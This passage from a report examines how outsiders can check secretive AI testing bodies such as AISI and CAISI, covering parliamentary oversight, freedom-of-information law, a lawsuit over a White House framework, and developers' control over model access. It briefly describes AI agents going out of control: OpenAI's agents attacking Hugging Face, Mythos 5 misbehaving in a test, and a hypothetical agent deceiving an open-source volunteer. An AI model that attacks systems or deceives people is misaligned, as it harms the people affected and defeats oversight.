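AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing that week. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It said that some work remained, and that it was explaining the changes in the hope of helping others who do similar work.

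American agencies gave similar advice two weeks later. In ten voluntary practices that CAISSI helped to write, they advised testers to limit agents to an approved list of network connections and to pass that traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also asked organisations to share incident details with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. Nothing in the practices shows that the advice came from AISI's report, but both documents are now available to American testers.

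The practices also cover near misses, which National Law Review describes as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Near misses offer lessons with little harm done, but outsiders rarely learn of them unless the organisation discloses them. Narayan has promised changes to a British cyber security bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. ASPI notes that Australia wants AI companies to report agents that go out of control to the affected organisation and to Australia's signals intelligence agency. The next such agent might try to deceive a volunteer who maintains a different open-source project, and that volunteer would still hear nothing unless one of the recipients of these reports published a warning.

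## Whether outsiders can check a body that keeps its evidence secret

When a testing body keeps its evidence secret, the public can't tell whether its conclusions are right or whether it had a good reason for the secrecy. Elected politicians, judges and experts with security clearance could check both on the public's behalf. The value of their checks depends mainly on what they can see and what they are free to say afterwards.

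### Parliament and the Intelligence and Security Committee

House of Commons select committees do most of the scrutiny of British government departments. They question ministers and officials, ask for documents and sometimes hear evidence in private. But their members don't normally have security clearance, and if a minister refuses to hand over papers, a committee needs the backing of the whole House to get them. A committee could ask AISI's director how many findings the institute withheld last year, but would be very unlikely to see a transcript from a weapons test.

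A hearing can still lead to a document being made public. Burnham asked AISI to publish its four-page letter on the afternoon he cited it before a parliamentary committee. But he chose to ask, and he was using the letter to support his own argument.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is the committee that does see secrets. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and other security work listed in a memorandum between the committee and the Prime Minister.

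AISI is outside the ISC's remit unless ministers have amended the committee's 2013 memorandum to include it. AISI is not one of the three agencies, and the memorandum, agreed ten years before AISI existed, lists particular units, such as Defence Intelligence and the National Security Secretariat in the Cabinet Office. AISI's move into the Cabinet Office doesn't add it to that list. The committee can still examine GCHQ's side of any joint work, including the NCSC's, so it might see some of AISI's findings in a partner's files.

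The ISC has complained for years that ministers were giving security work to departments it doesn't oversee. Ministers answered that the ordinary select committees could examine that work. This is only partly true for AISI, because those committees can examine its budget and priorities but not its most sensitive evidence.

Adding AISI to the memorandum would help, though the public would still learn little directly. The Prime Minister can require the ISC to leave sensitive passages out of its published reports, and the committee prints asterisks in their place. Its members could probably tell whether an official's reason for secrecy was sincere, but they would need scientific help to judge the soundness of a biology test.

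### Congress

Several congressional committees share oversight of this testing in the United States. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the National Security Agency, so they are the natural ones to examine the classified cyber tests that President Trump ordered in June. Other committees oversee CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

A committee's power to force officials to answer depends largely on which party controls it. In August the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about an unrelated research programme. They admitted that as members of the minority they "lack the ability to compel you to be forthright" at a hearing, and asked for a briefing instead.

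Members of Congress also wrote letters asking about AI testing, Budd in June and Khanna and five Democratic senators in August. The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, according to MeriTalk. The Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, says Congress had asked why CAISI stopped publishing but mentions no answer. Budd's party controlled the Senate, so being in the majority did not guarantee a quick result either.

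Congress has more power when the administration needs something from it. GOLD EAGLE, Trump's clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate voted in August to extend it to 11 December, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). An administration official had acknowledged that without the protection the effort was "fundamentally challenged".

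Congress could therefore demand to see the clearinghouse's rules before extending the protection again. Refusing to extend it would be awkward, because the clearinghouse is supposed to help fix flaws in software that hospitals and banks use.

### Freedom of information in Britain

Journalists and other members of the public can request government documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department, but several exemptions are likely to apply to its work.

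Section 23 of the Act exempts any information that came from, or relates to, the security bodies it lists. Officials can refuse a request for this information without considering whether the public would benefit from an answer. The list includes GCHQ, and so covers the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, but it doesn't include AISI. Section 24 covers other information that officials need to withhold for national security, but they must weigh the public interest in releasing it.

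Suppose someone asks how many novices took part in AISI's laboratory studies, a number the institute left out of its Trends Report. If AISI ran the studies alone, officials would have to explain why national security required them to withhold the number, or use a separate exemption for unfinished research, and in either case weigh the public interest. If the number came from GCHQ, they could simply refuse. The more closely AISI works with GCHQ, the less of its work the public can obtain through such requests.

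A requester who is refused information can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. The commissioner can normally inspect the withheld material, but a minister can sign a certificate that makes a national security claim much harder to challenge. A separate exemption for companies' confidential information may cover much of what developers tell AISI about unreleased models.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

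The American records law had a public test in 2026 over the executive order's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Officials finished the framework around 1 August. The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement.

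Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text, the terms of participation, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified tests or any results.

Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that secret rules disable the other checks too, because Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group added that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before, so Americans shouldn't blindly trust it to apply unseen rules fairly. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

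The White House argued that parts of the process must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Protecting classified information is a good reason to withhold the tests, but a weaker reason to withhold the rules.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information reported the refusal in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its *Vaughn index*, a list in which an agency describes each record it withheld and explains why.

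| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Officials' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged advice or deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

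Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they couldn't separate out any part for release. The second claim is hard to accept for the framework, because the President had already described its purpose in a public order. It is more plausible for the messages about trusted partners. Officials said the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists and that a foreign spy could use them to locate an unreleased model.

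The national security claim also seems to conflict with officials' earlier statements. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the executive order classifies the tests and the threshold for covering a model, not the framework. In August a White House official reportedly said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, which the rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested a document.

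In the index, officials listed no terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, and the only record they cited on the framework's legal authority was the draft of the order itself. A reader can't tell whether the search missed other records.

### What a judge can decide

Requesters can challenge a refusal in federal court. Judges consider the decision afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify withholding the records, according to a court opinion published by U.S. Courts. They can also inspect the documents in private. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the 30 records.

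In national security cases, however, judges usually give a lot of weight to officials' predictions of harm. In a 2025 case about intelligence records, described in the Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), the court said the "driving inquiry" was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. That question leaves out how much the public would gain from the document.

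Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Protect Democracy told the court that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because companies were releasing new models under rules outsiders could not see. ITPro reported that OpenAI and Anthropic launched three new models in one day between the filing of the suit and the refusal.

If Protect Democracy wins everything it asked for, the public will be able to read the rules for reviewing models but still won't know whether any particular test was sound.

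### Outside experts with clearance

Experts can check a test itself, provided they see enough of it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake it made along the way. An outside reviewer who receives only a summary of a weapons test has the same problem and needs the transcripts.

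Britain has some experience of letting an outsider read secrets and report in public. In 2016 David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. He and a small team with security clearance read classified case studies. He concluded in his published report that the case was proven for three of the powers but not yet for a fourth. His team included a former senior GCHQ technologist. Critics could object to that, but someone without that background might have struggled to understand the evidence.

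After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and published their own account in August, on the same day as OpenAI's. Protect Democracy contrasted this with the government's silence about its own approach to testing. The comparison is a little unfair, since an attack that has already happened is easier to discuss than a weakness nobody has used. But the investigation shows that outsiders can study a large body of unpublished evidence and report on it within weeks.

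A reviewer also needs some freedom to choose what to read. Suppose a testing body has withheld 200 findings and kept ten of them secret only because they were embarrassing. A reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who reads 40 has about a 90% chance. If the body chooses which 20 the reviewer reads, it can leave out all ten.

Security clearance also gives the government control over reviewers, because officials decide who gets it and can take it away. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism. Reviewers would be less tempted to do so if they served a fixed term and had to report to Parliament or Congress as well as to the body under review.

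### A written procedure for keeping secrets

American agencies already follow a written procedure for a similar problem. When government hackers find an unknown flaw in software, they can tell its maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* sets out how officials choose. ("Equities" here means the interests at stake.)

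Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a new flaw to a board whose members come from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. Any agency with an interest in the flaw says so within days. The members try to agree, and vote if they can't. The default is to tell the maker unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board must review any flaw it keeps secret each year.

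AISI and CAISSI could adopt a procedure like this for their findings, and a department responsible for hospitals or small businesses could have a vote. Whoever wanted secrecy would have to justify it, and the yearly review would resemble the one in Navaie's proposal for logged restrictions.

The American process has weaknesses that a testing body would probably copy. The National Security Agency, which has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, also runs the board's secretariat. Everyone on the board works for the government, so no member directly represents the volunteers who maintain software or the clinics that depend on it.

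The charter also exempts some flaws that the government learned about under confidentiality agreements. For AI testing, a similar exemption could cover almost every finding, because developers hand over unreleased models in confidence. Axios reported that the White House framework was supposed to include non-disclosure requirements for this situation. A procedure for AI findings would have to state which results a developer could keep confidential and for how long.

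Outsiders also learn too little from the published figures to judge the board's work. The government says it revealed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep secret. It didn't say how many others it kept, so outsiders can't tell whether the board mostly releases flaws or mostly keeps them. Counts of published AI evaluations have the same problem. CAISI's recent public reports are mostly about Chinese models, but outsiders can't tell how selective CAISI is in what it publishes without knowing how many American models it tested.

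The process also failed to prevent the best-known disaster involving a secret flaw. The National Security Agency reportedly used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for years before thieves obtained its tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. Two months later, a program called WannaCry used the weakness to lock computers around the world. It disrupted at least a third of hospital and other health trusts in England, many of which hadn't installed the patch. The process existed at the time, although the White House had not yet published the charter. A board that weighs the risk of a leak can still easily underestimate it.

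### CAISSI's line to the White House

Outside checks matter more when the people receiving a finding have a stake in it, which is the concern about CAISSI's informal reporting to a White House office. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, described that reporting to the Associated Press in November. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center.

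Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the center's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the center. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Axios reported that the head of NIST would fill in while the Commerce Department looked for a replacement. By November the center still had no permanent director. A permanent director might have been better able to resist pressure.

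Neither former official told the Associated Press that anyone had changed a finding. But if someone did, outsiders would have almost no way of noticing while the center's reports were secret. Publishing the reports would make it much riskier to alter one, because the developer and the center's own scientists would recognise that the published version was wrong. If the reports have to stay secret, the center could send each one to a congressional committee and the White House at the same time, so that nobody could quietly rewrite it.

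Supporters of the new arrangement argue that closeness to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, since even an independent center doesn't protect anyone if the President's advisers ignore it. Transformer noted that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

AISI's experience also suggests that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish. Its chief technology officer advised the Prime Minister while the institute was releasing its evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But British ministers wanted AISI's work to be visible, whereas the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing.

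The argument about money is weaker, because Congress could give the center more money without changing who it reports to. A House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law and give it $20 million a year, twice its current budget. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed at a hearing in July that the center could use more resources.

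### Access that developers can refuse

AISI, by contrast, depends on developers to show it unreleased models voluntarily, and the most important developers are American. Both facts caused it trouble in September 2026.

Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September fears in Britain that such models would be reviewed only in Washington. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access.

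On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models.

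Accounts differ on whether this was new. A senior American official told Politico that it had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard, described it as a change of policy. AISI's quick evaluation of Mythos Preview in April doesn't show which account is right, because American agencies could have tested the model earlier.

In October Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. Google, which makes that model, was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Narayan named no model from OpenAI or Anthropic. He said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".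 His statement is good evidence that AISI had kept or regained some access, but not that the dispute was over.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling an AI model in Britain. This would give AISI more power over companies, but it would help much less if the US government told a company not to share a model, because the company could obey by releasing the model in Britain later or not at all.

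### Whether fear of losing access discourages publication

A tester that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them. If AISI publishes a damaging report about a company's model, the company can refuse to hand over its next model. AISI would then lose the chance to find dangers before release, and its staff could sincerely decide that staying quiet about one problem was worth it to keep finding others. They could do this without suppressing a report, by leaving out the model's name, publishing an average, or waiting until a newer model had made the finding outdated.

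The American government could put more pressure on AISI than a company could. A developer that refuses testing on its own may look as if it has something to hide, and AISI can still test its rivals. If the White House asks every American developer to delay testing, none of them looks bad, and AISI could lose access to several of the most advanced models at once. British officials might therefore hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the American government, as well as those that embarrass a company.

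None of the official statements or press reports on the September dispute shows that AISI has withheld a finding for fear of losing access. AISI has sometimes left out models' names, as a tester with that fear would, but it has given other reasons for doing so, including safety and a wish to describe general trends.

Some of AISI's publications point the other way. In August it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind most of the misbehaviour in its failed test. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI a few weeks later, but this does not appear to have been a punishment. Anthropic had publicly thanked AISI for its handling of the incident, and AISI said the company had told it that no organisation outside the United States had the new model. In October, after the dispute, AISI published another study that was just as unflattering to Mythos 5.

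These reports can't rule out a less visible effect, in which AISI decides not to write up a finding, because that would leave no public trace. Former staff might eventually describe such a finding, or a cleared reviewer might come across one in the files. In the meantime, AISI could publish a yearly list of the developers that gave it a model before release and those that refused. Readers could then check whether refusals tend to follow critical reports, and whether AISI's reports become milder after a refusal. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has already disclosed one refusal, in his September letter about Mythos 5.1.
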